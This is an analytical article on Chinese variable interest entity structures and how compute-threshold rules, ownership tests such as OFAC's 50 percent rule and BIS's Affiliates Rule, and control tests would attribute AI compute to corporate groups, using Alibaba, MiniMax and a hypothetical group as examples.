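# Variable interest entities and the attribution of AI compute by share ownership

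## Counting compute by customer, and companies held by contract

In Chinese business, a variable interest entity (VIE) is a company that another company controls through contracts without owning its shares. Many of China's large technology groups, including Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, use VIEs to hold their Chinese internet licences. The arrangement dates from around 2000 and grew out of Chinese limits on foreign investment. VIEs now also matter because governments have begun to regulate the computing power, or "compute", that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence. Some rules and proposals count compute by customer, so they must define which companies to treat as one customer. A rule that considers only share ownership would count a VIE and the group that controls it as separate customers.

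### Why a threshold needs a rule for grouping customers

Regulators count compute in several units, and only some of them require knowing who owns whom. US export regulations set performance limits for a single chip, which an exporter can check against a datasheet. A limit per country depends only on where the chip is going. The AI Diffusion Rule, a US framework of January 2025, included limits per country. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) puts the cap for each country in the middle tier at roughly 50,000 H100s, a widely used NVIDIA data-center AI chip, between 2025 and 2027.

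The same framework also had an allowance per buyer, set out in *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls. It let exporters send the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year to "a single ultimate consignee", the party abroad that finally receives the goods. BIS never enforced the framework and rescinded it in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), but the wording illustrates the problem, because the limit for a corporate group depends on what counts as "single". If each subsidiary counts separately, a group that orders through four of them could receive the equivalent of about 6,800 H100s a year.

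Thresholds that trigger duties have the same weakness as ceilings. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes that cloud providers check the identity of customers whose compute use passes a threshold. The paper concedes that providers will find it hard to tell in advance who will pass it, because use adds up over time, and it suggests earlier warnings, for instance at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. Providers can easily get the raw numbers, because they bill by chip type and chip hours. But they bill each account separately, and one corporate group can have many accounts.

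If a duty begins at a threshold T and a group wants an amount of compute C, the group escapes the duty by dividing its order evenly among more than C/T companies. Two companies are enough for any amount below 2T. This can happen without any intent to evade, because large groups set up subsidiaries for tax, licensing and hiring reasons, and each subsidiary may rent its own servers.

*Compute attribution* means deciding which company or group a quantity of rented or purchased computing power counts against. It requires a test for when to treat two companies as linked, and most candidate tests are of two kinds. An *ownership test* links companies when one holds a set share of the other's equity, often 50 percent. A *control test* links them when one can direct the other, whether through shares, a contract or other means. Either kind can group companies that should be counted separately. For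 example, two rival AI developers may have the same investment fund as a backer, and a test loose enough to add their compute together would give each one duties because of purchases it knew nothing about.

The name on a contract may reveal little about who gets the compute. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, reported that the British cloud company Nscale had rented out the chips, in a Norwegian data center, to Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese group behind TikTok. Spring supplied 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale's filings for a US stock listing did not mention ByteDance directly, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer. This is still one of the easier kinds of case for attribution, because the compute can be counted as ByteDance's once Spring is identified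 as its subsidiary.

Most work on the subject has focused on customers who try to avoid detection. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) warns of "structured" training runs, in which a developer spreads one workload over several cloud providers. Splitting an order among affiliated companies has much the same effect on the compute counted for each customer, and it can happen at a single provider that sees every contract. The same paper says that frontier AI involves few enough customers, mostly large corporations, for providers to check each one thoroughly. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe two such checks. Exporters would search corporate filings and other public records for concealed ownership before a sale, and auditors would examine how much capacity cloud providers had given to their customers. They rate both as moderately effective.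 Both checks also depend on first deciding how to attribute compute, since an auditor who adds up capacity by customer must already know which accounts to count together.

### The unit: total processing performance

US export rules measure the power of AI chips in *total processing performance* (TPP). BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the definition:

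TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, summed over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate computations (D = A × B + C), in trillions, that the unit can do per second. The formula doubles this number because the industry counts each computation as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers therefore scores 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip handles several number formats, the format with the highest TPP counts. The rule uses the chip's speed on dense matrices, even if it has a faster mode for sparse ones, in which it can skip many zeros.

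For the H100, this last point halves the headline figure. NVIDIA's datasheet lists a sparse speed of 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the more powerful SXM version. The dense speed is 1,979 trillion, which *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025) also uses. Multiplying that by 8 bits gives 15,832 TPP. The 16-bit figures give the same result, and Rhodium Group's equivalence of 790 million TPP to roughly 50,000 chips works out to 15,800 each. The weaker PCIe version scores about 12,100.

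TPP measures a rate, so a company that rents 100 chips for a day has the same TPP as one that rents them for a year, though the second can do 365 times the work. TPP is also only a rough way to compare chip generations. Khan and colleagues caution that it treats operations on 4-bit and 8-bit numbers as directly comparable, although developers cannot yet use the 4-bit speed of newer chips for much of their work. On the server specifications they list, a B200 has about 36,000 TPP, and a B300, whose 4-bit mode is faster, has about 54,000. The roughly 2,000 B200s that ByteDance's subsidiary rented in Norway therefore total about 72 million TPP.

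### The VIE structure from top to bottom

The top company in a typical VIE structure is an offshore parent, most often registered in the Cayman Islands, whose shares foreign investors can buy in New York or Hong Kong. The parent owns a Hong Kong company, which many groups include because dividends paid from mainland China to Hong Kong can qualify for a lower withholding tax. The Hong Kong company owns all of a mainland subsidiary, known in China as a *wholly foreign-owned enterprise*, or WFOE. Each company down to the WFOE is owned through shares by the one above it.

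The chain of share ownership ends at the WFOE. The *operating company* is a separate Chinese company that holds the licences the business needs and often has its own staff, contracts and subsidiaries. Its registered owners are *nominee shareholders*, usually founders or trusted executives with Chinese citizenship, who have signed away the rights that normally come with their shares. Contracts among the WFOE, the operating company and the nominees give the WFOE the votes and the profits. An investor who buys stock in New York therefore owns part of a Cayman company with contractual claims on the operating company, but no part of the operating company itself.

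Lawyers devised the arrangement to get around China's 1990s ban on foreign investment in telecommunications services, which regulators also applied to internet content. The country's young web portals needed capital that they could hardly raise at home. Sina, one of the largest, left the restricted business in a company owned by Chinese individuals, tied that company by contract to the group that foreigners could invest in, and listed the group's offshore parent on Nasdaq in April 2000. Its rivals Sohu and NetEase followed within months, and people in the trade still call the structure the "Sina model". China later allowed foreigners to hold minority or half stakes in parts of the sector, but by then the structure had become the normal way for a Chinese internet company to list abroad.

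The term "variable interest entity" (VIE) comes from American accounting and is newer than the arrangement it describes. The US Financial Accounting Standards Board introduced it in 2003, after the energy company Enron had collapsed with large debts hidden in separate partnerships. In accounting, a VIE is an entity that cannot be analysed by voting shares alone, for instance because its shareholders have no real power over it or bear little of its risk. The category is not specific to China, and a Delaware trust that holds car loans can be a VIE. The standard determines who must include such an entity in their own accounts, based on power over the entity and economic exposure to it.

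In Chinese business usage, by contrast, "the VIE" means the operating company that a group controls by contract, and people often use the term for the whole arrangement. An operating company whose nominees have signed away their rights will normally be a VIE under US accounting rules too. But a group that reports under international standards, as Tencent does, may have a VIE in the business sense even though its accounts never use the US category. Here, "VIE structure" means the whole Chinese arrangement, from the offshore parent to the nominees, and "operating company" means the licensed company that the group controls by contract.

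### The example group

Attribution tests can be compared by applying them to the same hypothetical group. Its parent is a Cayman company whose shares trade abroad and whose managers run it from Singapore. The parent wholly owns a Singapore subsidiary, which rents 7 million TPP of computing power. The parent also has a WFOE in mainland China, and contracts bind a Chinese operating company to that WFOE. The group owns no shares in the operating company, which belongs to two founders with stakes of 60 and 40 percent. The operating company wholly owns a Malaysian subsidiary, which rents another 7 million TPP.

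| Company | Who owns its shares | Compute it rents |
|---|---|---|
| Cayman parent, with its management in Singapore | Investors on a stock exchange abroad | None |
| Singapore subsidiary | Cayman parent, 100% | 7 million TPP (about 442 H100s) |
| WFOE in mainland China | The group, 100% | None |
| Chinese operating company | Two founders, 60% and 40%; the group, 0% | None |
| Malaysian subsidiary | Operating company, 100% | 7 million TPP (about 442 H100s) |

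Suppose that cloud providers had to carry out extra due diligence on any customer that rents 12 million TPP or more, which is about 758 H100s. No government has such a tier, but the number comes from the same BIS rule that rescinded the Diffusion framework. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), that rule requires a licence for advanced chips when they will serve a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in China and certain other countries. The US rule adds up compute at one data center or across linked ones, whereas the hypothetical tier would add it up by customer, wherever the chips are.

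These quantities are small by the standards of frontier AI. Khan and colleagues count 200,000 H100s and H200s in xAI's Colossus cluster as of June 2025, and the group's two orders together come to less than 0.5% of that. Each order would still cost about $11 million a year at the median rental price in the same analysis, which is $22.58 an hour for a server with eight H200s, which compute as fast as H100s.

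Each subsidiary rents 58 percent of the threshold. A provider using the warning levels from the 2023 proposal would get the first warning about each of them and the second about neither. Together they rent 14 million TPP, or about 884 H100s, which is 2 million TPP over the threshold. Even a provider that held both contracts would need a rule for whether to count the subsidiaries as one customer or two. If it traces share ownership up from the Malaysian company, it reaches the operating company and then two individuals, but not the Cayman parent or anything the parent owns. If it also traces contracts, it gets from the operating company to the WFOE, and from there to the Cayman parent, which also owns the Singapore subsidiary.

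## The contracts that replace shares, and how firmly they hold

Tracing contracts from the example group's operating company up to its Cayman parent makes sense only if the contracts can substitute for shares. A shareholder pays in capital, votes, collects profits and can sell the stake. The WFOE takes on each of these roles through roughly one contract. The case for adding the two companies' compute together depends on what the nominees keep.

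Alibaba (2026) describes such a set of contracts in its US annual report for the year to March 2026. One of the operating companies they cover is Alibaba Cloud Computing Ltd., in which the listed group owns no shares.

### One contract for each right

The first contract is a loan from the WFOE to the nominees, who use the money to set up or buy the operating company. An ordinary parent would invest the money directly and receive shares. Alibaba's nominees may use their loans only to acquire the operating company or for business activities that Alibaba's subsidiary has agreed to. The nominees hold title to the shares and personally owe the debt, although in many VIE structures they can repay it only by handing over the shares.

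A power of attorney transfers the votes. Each of Alibaba's nominees "irrevocably authorizes any person designated by our subsidiary" to act as the shareholder, which includes voting and appointing directors. This contract matters most for compute attribution because directors decide what a company buys or rents. The nominee is still the shareholder of record and may also be able to revoke the authorization. Under China's Civil Code, either side can normally end an agency contract at any time and pay damages, and it is uncertain how far the word "irrevocably" overrides that rule.

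An exclusive option replaces the right to sell. Usually, the WFOE or anyone it names can buy the nominees' shares at any time for the lowest price the law allows, and the nominees promise to sell to nobody else. Under Alibaba's newer version, its subsidiary can call for a reduction in the operating company's existing capital and subscribe for new capital, which can shrink the nominees' stake without a sale. While limits on foreign ownership apply, the WFOE cannot use the option to become the full owner, but it can name another Chinese citizen to take the shares. In practice, the option is therefore a way to replace a nominee who resigns or stops cooperating. The company still has to register the change with the market regulator, and a hostile nominee can refuse to sign the papers.

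The nominees also pledge their shares to Alibaba's WFOE as security for the loan and their other promises. The pledge stops them from quietly selling to an outsider. If they default, the WFOE has first claim on the proceeds of an auction or sale, so the pledge protects the group's money better than its control. The pledge also helps with attribution, because in China a share pledge takes effect only when it is registered, and the register is public. An operating company whose shares are all pledged to one foreign-owned company is a good candidate for a VIE structure, even if the other contracts are unpublished.

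Instead of dividends, the operating company pays fees under an exclusive service agreement. The WFOE is its only supplier of those services and proposes the fee, which Alibaba sets to move "substantially all of the profits" to its subsidiary. The group's accounts allow a rough check. In the year to March 2026, its major operating companies incurred 21.5 billion yuan ($3.1 billion) in technical service fees, which turned what would have been an operating profit of about 21.3 billion yuan into an operating loss of 187 million yuan. The companies still kept 6.8 billion yuan of net income, nearly all from other sources.

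As a result, the nominees' shares have little book value. At the end of March 2026, the major operating companies had assets of 176 billion yuan and shareholders' equity of 1.3 billion, less than 1 percent of assets. They owed 105 billion to other companies in the group, so a nominee who kept the shares in breach of the contracts would take over a company whose largest creditor was its former parent.

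The last document, a spousal consent, addresses a risk of having a private person own shares on a company's behalf, and does not replace any shareholder right. Property acquired during a marriage generally belongs to both spouses in China, so a nominee's husband or wife could claim part of the operating company in a divorce. The spouse therefore signs a letter accepting the contracts and giving up any claim. These letters became common after the video site Tudou filed to list in New York in November 2010 and its founder's former wife sued for part of his stake in the operating company. A court froze some of the shares, and Tudou did not list until August 2011.

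Alibaba has reduced its dependence on individuals in another way. In most of its VIE structures, a Chinese limited company holds the operating company's shares, two partnerships each own half of that company, and selected managers own the partnerships. For Alibaba Cloud Computing Ltd., there are four such managers. A death or divorce among them does less damage than it would if a single founder held all the shares. But a cloud provider checking share ownership would have to trace it through a company and two partnerships to find the four people, and would still need to know who employs them.

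### Which companies use the structure

No single figure shows how common VIE structures are, partly because private groups seldom publish their contracts. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, counted 286 Chinese companies on the three main US exchanges in March 2025, with a total market value of about $1.1 trillion. That total includes companies that own their Chinese businesses through shares, but several of the most valuable, including Alibaba, PDD and JD.com, use VIEs. *China in Tax Havens* (2023), by Clayton, Coppola, Maggiori and Schreger, found that Chinese firms went from a negligible presence to more than half of all equity issuance in tax havens over about two decades. That figure includes offshore parents both with and without control contracts.

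The VIE structure has become rare among new overseas listings. Caixin's *Why China Is Cooling on VIE Structures* (2026) reports that 28 of the 470 overseas listings since China introduced a registration system in 2023, or 6 percent, used it. These 28 are mostly irrelevant to compute, because the groups that need the most of it listed years earlier.

Chinese AI developers fall on both sides of the line:

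| Developer | How the group holds its Chinese business |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | Contracts for licensed businesses, including Alibaba Cloud Computing Ltd.; shares for most of the rest |
| Baidu | Contracts for licensed businesses, including the company Baidu Netcom; shares for others |
| Tencent | Contracts for licensed businesses, including Shenzhen Tencent Computer Systems, whose registered owners are Tencent's founders; shares for others |
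| Moonshot AI | Contracts, as of April 2026 |
| StepFun | Moving from contracts to shares in 2026 |
| MiniMax | Shares, since it ended its control contracts in June 2025 |
| Zhipu | Shares, with a Chinese company at the top |

A group that uses VIEs may still do most of its business outside them. Alibaba's major VIEs brought in 12 percent of its revenue from outside customers in the year to March 2026, or 120 billion of 1,024 billion yuan. Alibaba says its subsidiaries hold most of its assets and operations. An ownership test would therefore attribute most of the group correctly.

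The property, equipment and intangible assets of Alibaba's major operating companies grew from 18.4 billion to 43.9 billion yuan ($6.4 billion) in one year, and from 8 to 15 percent of the group total. These companies, whose shares Alibaba does not own, accounted for a third of the group's increase in such assets. The figure includes intangible assets as well as servers, but the timing fits Alibaba's spending on AI infrastructure. Much of the money came from the group's other companies, which sent the major operating companies 72 billion yuan during the year and got 47 billion back.

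Alibaba Cloud Computing Ltd. also supplies other AI developers. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists a cap of $115 million on MiniMax's purchases of cloud services from the company in 2026, rising to $135 million in 2028. MiniMax has to disclose the deal because Alibaba is a large shareholder in it, and Hong Kong's listing rules treat such a shareholder's subsidiaries as connected to the company. MiniMax calls Alibaba Cloud Computing Ltd. "a subsidiary" of Alibaba without qualification. The listing rules allow this because they count any company in a group's consolidated accounts as the group's subsidiary, so at least one rule in use already attributes this cloud company to Alibaba.

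MiniMax itself had a VIE structure until shortly before it listed in January 2026. One of its main Chinese companies, Shanghai MiniMax, held a licence for internet information services, and foreigners may generally own no more than half of a company in that business. Shanghai MiniMax's registered owners were therefore MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, and an employee. In May 2025 the group bought all of Shanghai MiniMax's shares for 9.9 million yuan, and in June it ended the VIE contracts. It also moved two domain names to two new companies, which took over responsibility for the licences. Yan owns 99 percent of the first new company, which wholly owns the second. The two companies run parts of MiniMax's apps and websites for a fee that covers their costs plus a profit, capped at $4 million for 2026.

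After the reorganisation, an ownership test covers Shanghai MiniMax. The reorganisation also created two small companies that the group neither owns nor controls by contract, although the founder who controls MiniMax also controls them. Their fees are tiny compared with MiniMax's spending on cloud services, so they could account for little compute now. But a larger group could use the same design for a company that rents servers, and checking for the standard set of VIE contracts would not reveal the connection.

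Zhipu never needed the contracts at the top of its group. The company, whose English name is Knowledge Atlas, identifies itself in *Proposed Issue of A Shares and Listing on the Sci-Tech Board* as a joint stock company established in China. It listed in Hong Kong through H shares, which are Hong Kong-traded shares in a mainland company, and raised about HK$4.35 billion, according to Conventus Law.

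Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, is closer to the classic pattern. Caixin's *China's Scrutiny of Offshore Listing Structure Clouds AI Firms' IPO Paths* (2026) reports that Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, holds about 79 percent of the Chinese company, while Alibaba, Tencent and other investors put more than $2.2 billion into the group offshore. Someone who read only the Chinese share register would think Moonshot was Yang's private business.

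### Where control has failed

Alibaba was also at the centre of the best-known dispute over such contracts. In 2009 and 2010 its founder, Jack Ma, moved the shares of Alipay, the group's payment business, to a Chinese company that he mostly owned. Contracts kept Alipay under the group's control at first. In early 2011 Alibaba's management ended those contracts, arguing that the central bank would not license a payment company under foreign control of any kind. In May, Yahoo, which owned about 43 percent of Alibaba, told its investors that neither Alibaba's board nor its shareholders had approved these steps. Alibaba replied that the board had known about them. They settled in July on terms that gave Alibaba part of Alipay's profits and between $2 billion and $6 billion if Alipay later listed or was sold.

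Ma was on both sides of the Alipay contracts, because he led the parent and was the main owner of the company that received the shares. No nominee defied the parent's management, though people often cite the case as proof that a nominee can take the company. The episode shows that contractual control belongs in practice to whoever manages the group, which is alarming for an investor who thought it belonged to the shareholders. A regulator counting compute would have less reason to worry, because Alibaba and Alipay had common management while the contracts ran, and Ma still led Alibaba and controlled Alipay after they ended. A test based only on contracts would have separated the two companies too early.

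GigaMedia, a Nasdaq-listed games company run from Taiwan, lost control of its Shanghai game business, T2CN, to a local manager. In July 2010 it tried to remove T2CN's head, Wang Ji, but Wang kept the seals and registration papers of the Chinese companies. A company seal works much like an authorised signature in China, and without it new managers struggle to operate bank accounts or sign contracts. GigaMedia stopped including T2CN in its accounts from that month and eventually gave up the business.

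This is better evidence that contracts can fail, but shares might not have protected GigaMedia either. The British chip designer Arm had the same trouble at Arm China, a joint venture in which it owned nearly half the shares. The venture's board voted in June 2020 to dismiss the chief executive, but he kept the company seal and stayed until 2022. In both disputes, an uncooperative manager had possession of the company. Contracts make that problem worse, since the parent must first prove that it has the right to give orders, but they don't cause it. Such cases also can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because only a few are well known among the hundreds of groups that have used VIE structures since 2000, and disputes settled quietly would go uncounted.

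Courts have said little about how firmly these contracts hold. The judgment that lawyers cite most came from China's Supreme People's Court in 2016 and involved Ambow, an education company listed in New York. In 2009, Ambow's operating company agreed to buy a majority stake in private schools in Changsha, paying partly in Ambow stock. After the stock collapsed, the seller, a property developer called Yaxing, asked the courts to void the sale, arguing that the VIE structure let foreigners into compulsory education, which was closed to them. The Supreme People's Court consulted the Ministry of Education and upheld the sale.

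Ambow's win reasonably reassured the market, because a ruling for Yaxing would have encouraged anyone who regretted a deal with an operating company to attack its VIE structure. But the dispute was over the sale of the schools, so the court did not have to decide whether a WFOE could make a nominee vote as instructed or give up shares, and it did not rule on the validity of the structure as such. A 2012 judgment by the same court is less reassuring. It treated as void an arrangement in which a mainland company held shares in Minsheng Bank for Chinachem, a Hong Kong group, because the purpose was to get around limits on foreign ownership of banks. As in a VIE structure, one party supplied the money and another was the registered owner. Alibaba still warns investors that its contracts "have not been tested in a PRC court".

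### The structure's standing in Chinese law

A 2015 draft of China's Foreign Investment Law would have covered contractual control and looked at who had "actual control" of a company. The final law, in force since January 2020, does not mention such contracts. But its definition of foreign investment also covers other methods that laws, administrative regulations or the State Council may specify, so the government could later bring VIE structures under the law without amending it. Alibaba tells investors that it would have to take further steps if that happened and its businesses were on the list of restricted sectors.

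Huang, Yi and Li think the silence is deliberate. In the abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Huang, Yi & Li on the Legality of the VIE Structure* (2026), they call it "strategic ambiguity", a way for China to protect national security and let its companies raise money abroad. They expect it to continue, and they consider the legal risk lower than some commentators claim. Their reading fits the record, since regulators have known about the structure for a quarter of a century and have let some of the country's largest companies depend on it without ever promising to leave it alone.

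The 2023 overseas listing rules gave VIE structures a formal procedure for the first time. Since 31 March 2023, a mainland business that wants to list abroad through an offshore parent has had to register with the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), which can consult the ministries responsible for the sector. Companies with VIE structures can apply, but by Caixin's count their approvals took 475 days, against 252 and 190 days for other routes. The CSRC has also begun to act against companies that skip the procedure. China Daily's *China to issue first fine for overseas listing rule breach* (2026) reports proposed penalties of 5.2 million yuan in the case of a food company that listed on Nasdaq through a merger without registering.

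In 2026 the CSRC went further and began to discourage the offshore parents themselves. The policy targeted "red-chip" companies, a wider class that includes every group with an offshore parent and a mainland business, whether shares or contracts connect them. In March, Bloomberg Law's *China Clamps Down on Key Route to Hong Kong IPOs After Boom* (2026) described the policy as short of an outright ban. Macau Daily Times' *Capital markets* reports that the CSRC's stated reasons included "relatively low ownership transparency", which also makes these companies' compute hard to attribute. According to Khaleej Times' *Hong Kong IPO pipeline set to suffer amid Beijing's scrutiny*, the state planning agency was separately concerned about oversight of how the companies spent the money they raised.

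The change soon affected AI companies. StepFun converted its main Shanghai company into a joint stock company on 3 April. The Standard's *Chinese AI startup StepFun to unwind offshore structure* attributes the decision to StepFun's heavy backing from state investors, and adds that Moonshot was still considering the same step. It would be harder for Moonshot, because its investors hold their rights in the offshore company and would have to renegotiate them. Caixin estimates that dismantling a VIE structure delays a listing by six to 12 months and can lead to taxes of 10 to 20 percent on parts of the transaction.

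The guidance became stricter in November. AsiaOne's *Beijing to bar young 'red-chip' firms from listing outside mainland China* (2026) reports, from unnamed sources, that the CSRC told law firms that red-chip companies founded since the 2023 rules must move their legal home to China before they can list abroad. The CSRC had approved Hong Kong listings for six red-chip companies so far in 2026, compared with 50 in 2025. The 2025 figure may be too high, because a law firm's count in the same article implies about 26 companies with offshore holdings, but approvals fell sharply by either count.

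China has also shown that it considers offshore parents within its reach. On 27 April its foreign-investment review office announced a decision against Meta's acquisition of the AI company Manus. Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* treats the decision as the first public block of its kind.

None of this invalidates existing control contracts. The November guidance, as reported, applies to young companies that want to list, so it doesn't affect older listed groups or companies content to stay private. If the guidance lasts, more of the new AI developers will have a Chinese parent and ordinary shareholdings, as Zhipu does, and an ownership test will work better on them. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent have no comparable reason to reorganise, so an attribution rule that relied on VIE structures dying out would miss parts of the largest groups.

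### When contractual control is enough for attribution

Doubts about enforcement matter most to investors, who need the contracts to hold for as long as they own the stock. Attributing compute depends mainly on who controls the operating company now. If a group directs that company today, it can use the servers the company rents, even if a nominee might break the contracts next year and win in court. The chance of a future breach is a poor reason to count the two companies separately in the meantime. Wholly owned subsidiaries are not counted separately for that reason, even though a subsidiary's manager can also lock the parent out.

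The power of attorney should weigh most in deciding whether a group has that kind of direction, because a company that can cast all the votes and choose the directors can decide how much compute the operating company rents and how to use it. The option supports that power by letting the group replace a nominee, and the service agreement shows who benefits. Neither the loan nor the pledge proves much alone, since a bank might have both. A service agreement alone is even weaker evidence. MiniMax, for example, pays its founder's two licence companies for services, and nobody could infer from those payments who gives the orders.

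If a full set of contracts is in force, a regulator could therefore presume that the WFOE's group and the operating company are one customer. The group could rebut this presumption with evidence that it had actually lost control. GigaMedia lost control of T2CN when its manager kept the seals, and it removed T2CN from its accounts. From then on, a regulator should have counted T2CN's servers against whoever was running it. The possibility of losing control would not be enough. Alibaba warns its investors at length that it could lose control, but in the same report it tells them that the contracts give it "the power to direct the activities of the VIEs", so it would find it hard to tell an export regulator that it lacks that power.

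Under this approach, the example group is one customer because the WFOE can choose the operating company's directors. The group's combined orders therefore trigger the due-diligence duty. If the parent cancelled the contracts and the two founders kept managing both sides, as Ma did with Alipay, the presumption would lapse and the count would return to 7 million for each subsidiary, even though the same people would still be in charge of the same servers. A contract test would also have to consider common management to cover that case.

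## Share-ownership tests and what they miss

The most familiar test for linking companies in US trade law counts only shares, not contracts or shared managers. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs US financial sanctions, requires Americans to freeze the assets of "blocked" people and companies. If blocked persons own 50 percent or more of a company, OFAC treats that company as blocked too, even if it is on no list. In September 2025 BIS adopted nearly the same test for its export lists. Neither agency designed the test for counting compute, but exporters and banks already have staff and software for tracing ownership, so a regulator who needed to group cloud customers would probably start with it.

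### How the 50 percent rule adds up holdings

The rule adds together the stakes of all blocked persons, so two who own 25 percent each are enough. It also counts indirect stakes, but OFAC includes only those that run through a company in which blocked persons already own at least half. A compliance officer can do the calculation in rounds:

1. Start with the set of listed persons.
2. Add every company in which members of the set together own 50 percent or more.
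3. Repeat step 2 until a round adds nobody.

Once a company enters the set, all of its shareholdings count in full. Davis Polk's *BIS adopts 50% rule* (2025) calls this the "light switch" principle. Suppose A is on the list and owns 50 percent of B, and B owns 50 percent of C. The first round adds B and the second adds C, although A's economic stake in C is only 25 percent (0.5 × 0.5). A third round would add a company half owned by C, in which A's stake would be 12.5 percent.

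The same principle can release a company in which the listed owner has a much larger stake. In Davis Polk's example, A owns 49 percent of B and 40 percent of C, and B owns the other 60 percent of C. A's economic stake in C is:

0.49 × 0.60 + 0.40 = 0.694

If A owns 40 percent of C directly and 49 percent of B, which owns the other 60 percent of C, then A is entitled to about 70 percent of whatever C earns for its shareholders. But the test doesn't attribute C to A. A's stake in B is below 50 percent, so B's shares in C don't count, and A's direct 40 percent is too little on its own. If A bought another 1 percent of B, the share of C counted as A's would jump from 40 to 100 percent, while A's economic stake would rise only from 69.4 to 70 percent.

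Extra layers of ownership widen the gap. If C owned 51 percent of a further company, D, and A owned the other 49 percent, the share-ownership test would miss D too, even though A's economic stake in it would be about 84 percent.

Multiplying the percentages along each chain would include both C and D. But it would exclude a company at the bottom of two 51 percent holdings, even though the owner at the top, with an economic stake of 26 percent, can normally outvote everyone else at each level. OFAC's method is better at finding that kind of owner. It is a rough measure of control, on the assumption that control comes from holding most of the shares.

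### The Affiliates Rule

BIS's main list is the Entity List, which names foreign companies and people that the government considers a risk to US security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to send them some or all of the items that US export rules cover. Before September 2025, a listing applied to the named company and its branches in the same country but not to legally separate subsidiaries. A listed company could therefore keep buying through a new subsidiary until BIS listed that too. Gibson Dunn's *A Watershed Moment for Export Controls* (2025) calls this a "whack-a-mole" problem.

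The Affiliates Rule extends the restrictions automatically to foreign companies owned 50 percent or more by listed parties. In an example from BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), one listed company owns 35 percent of an unlisted company and another owns 15 percent. Their combined stake is 50 percent, so the rule covers the unlisted company and any company in which it owns 50 percent or more. If the two listed owners face different restrictions, the stricter set applies, even if only the owner with 15 percent is subject to it.

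BIS also adds together the stakes held by parties on its different lists. Davis Polk gives the example that the rule would cover a company owned 30 percent by an Entity List party and 20 percent by a party on the separate list of military end users. US companies are exempt, whoever owns them.

Entity List restrictions pass down to subsidiaries but not up to parents. Thompson Hine's *BIS Expands Entity List End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025) reports from BIS's guidance that listing a subsidiary restricts neither its parent nor its sister companies. That makes sense for a sanction aimed at a named party, but a rule for counting compute would need to go further. A cloud provider starts with a customer that appears on no list, so it would have to trace ownership up to the top of the group and then down again to find its other customers in the same group.

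The Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September 2025 and was in force for only six weeks. BIS suspended it from 10 November, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) treats the suspension as part of their trade deal. Under BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), the rule would have returned automatically on 10 November 2026. Shortly before that date, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027.

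Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains that the older standard applies while the rule is suspended. Under that standard, even a wholly owned subsidiary of a listed company is outside the listing unless BIS has named it. BIS requested public comments, including on whether the threshold should be lower than 50 percent, but has not yet acted on them.

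### The example group under an ownership test

Suppose that the Affiliates Rule were in force and that the example group's two overseas subsidiaries wanted to buy chips instead of renting them. What the rule covered would depend on whom BIS had listed:

| BIS lists | The rule also covers | The rule leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Cayman parent | Singapore subsidiary, WFOE | Operating company, Malaysian subsidiary |
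| Operating company | Malaysian subsidiary | Cayman parent, Singapore subsidiary, WFOE |
| Both founders | Operating company, Malaysian subsidiary | Cayman parent, Singapore subsidiary, WFOE, unless the founders own half of the parent |

Each listing covers only one of the two subsidiaries. To restrict both, BIS would have to list a party on each side of the contracts.

The result is the same if a cloud provider uses majority ownership to group its customers. The example group owns 0 percent of the operating company, which owns 100 percent of the Malaysian subsidiary, so the group's stake in the subsidiary is also zero. The provider therefore counts two unrelated customers, and neither reaches the due-diligence threshold.

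BIS was aware that a company can control another without owning it. According to Thompson Hine, its guidance states that the rule "speaks only to ownership and not to control". Gibson Dunn explains that this is because control is hard to measure in practice. BIS does treat overlapping boards and "other indicia of control" as a red flag, which obliges the exporter to look further before shipping. An operating company whose directors the WFOE can choose would probably show such signs of control.

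If an exporter knows that a listed party owns any part of a foreign buyer, BIS requires it to find out how much, and generally to get a licence if it can't. With a VIE structure, the exporter can easily establish that the listed party owns no part of the buyer. It then has only the general advice to check that the goods are not meant for the listed party, which is a weaker safeguard than the rule for shareholdings.

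ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* points out a separate ban on dealing with a buyer that the exporter has reason to know is a front, agent or shell for unauthorised transactions. This ban might cover an operating company that existed only to buy chips for its parent, but many operating companies have their own staff and customers. If the Malaysian subsidiary ran servers for the operating company's own app, it could truthfully tell an exporter that nothing would go to the Cayman parent, even though the parent's managers directed the app and its profits went to the group.

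A red flag is also hard to use for a compute threshold. BIS can add a suspicious affiliate to the list by name, but a threshold that applies to every customer doesn't use a list. A provider that discovered common directors would still need to know whether to count 7 million TPP or 14 million.

### Options, founders and lower thresholds

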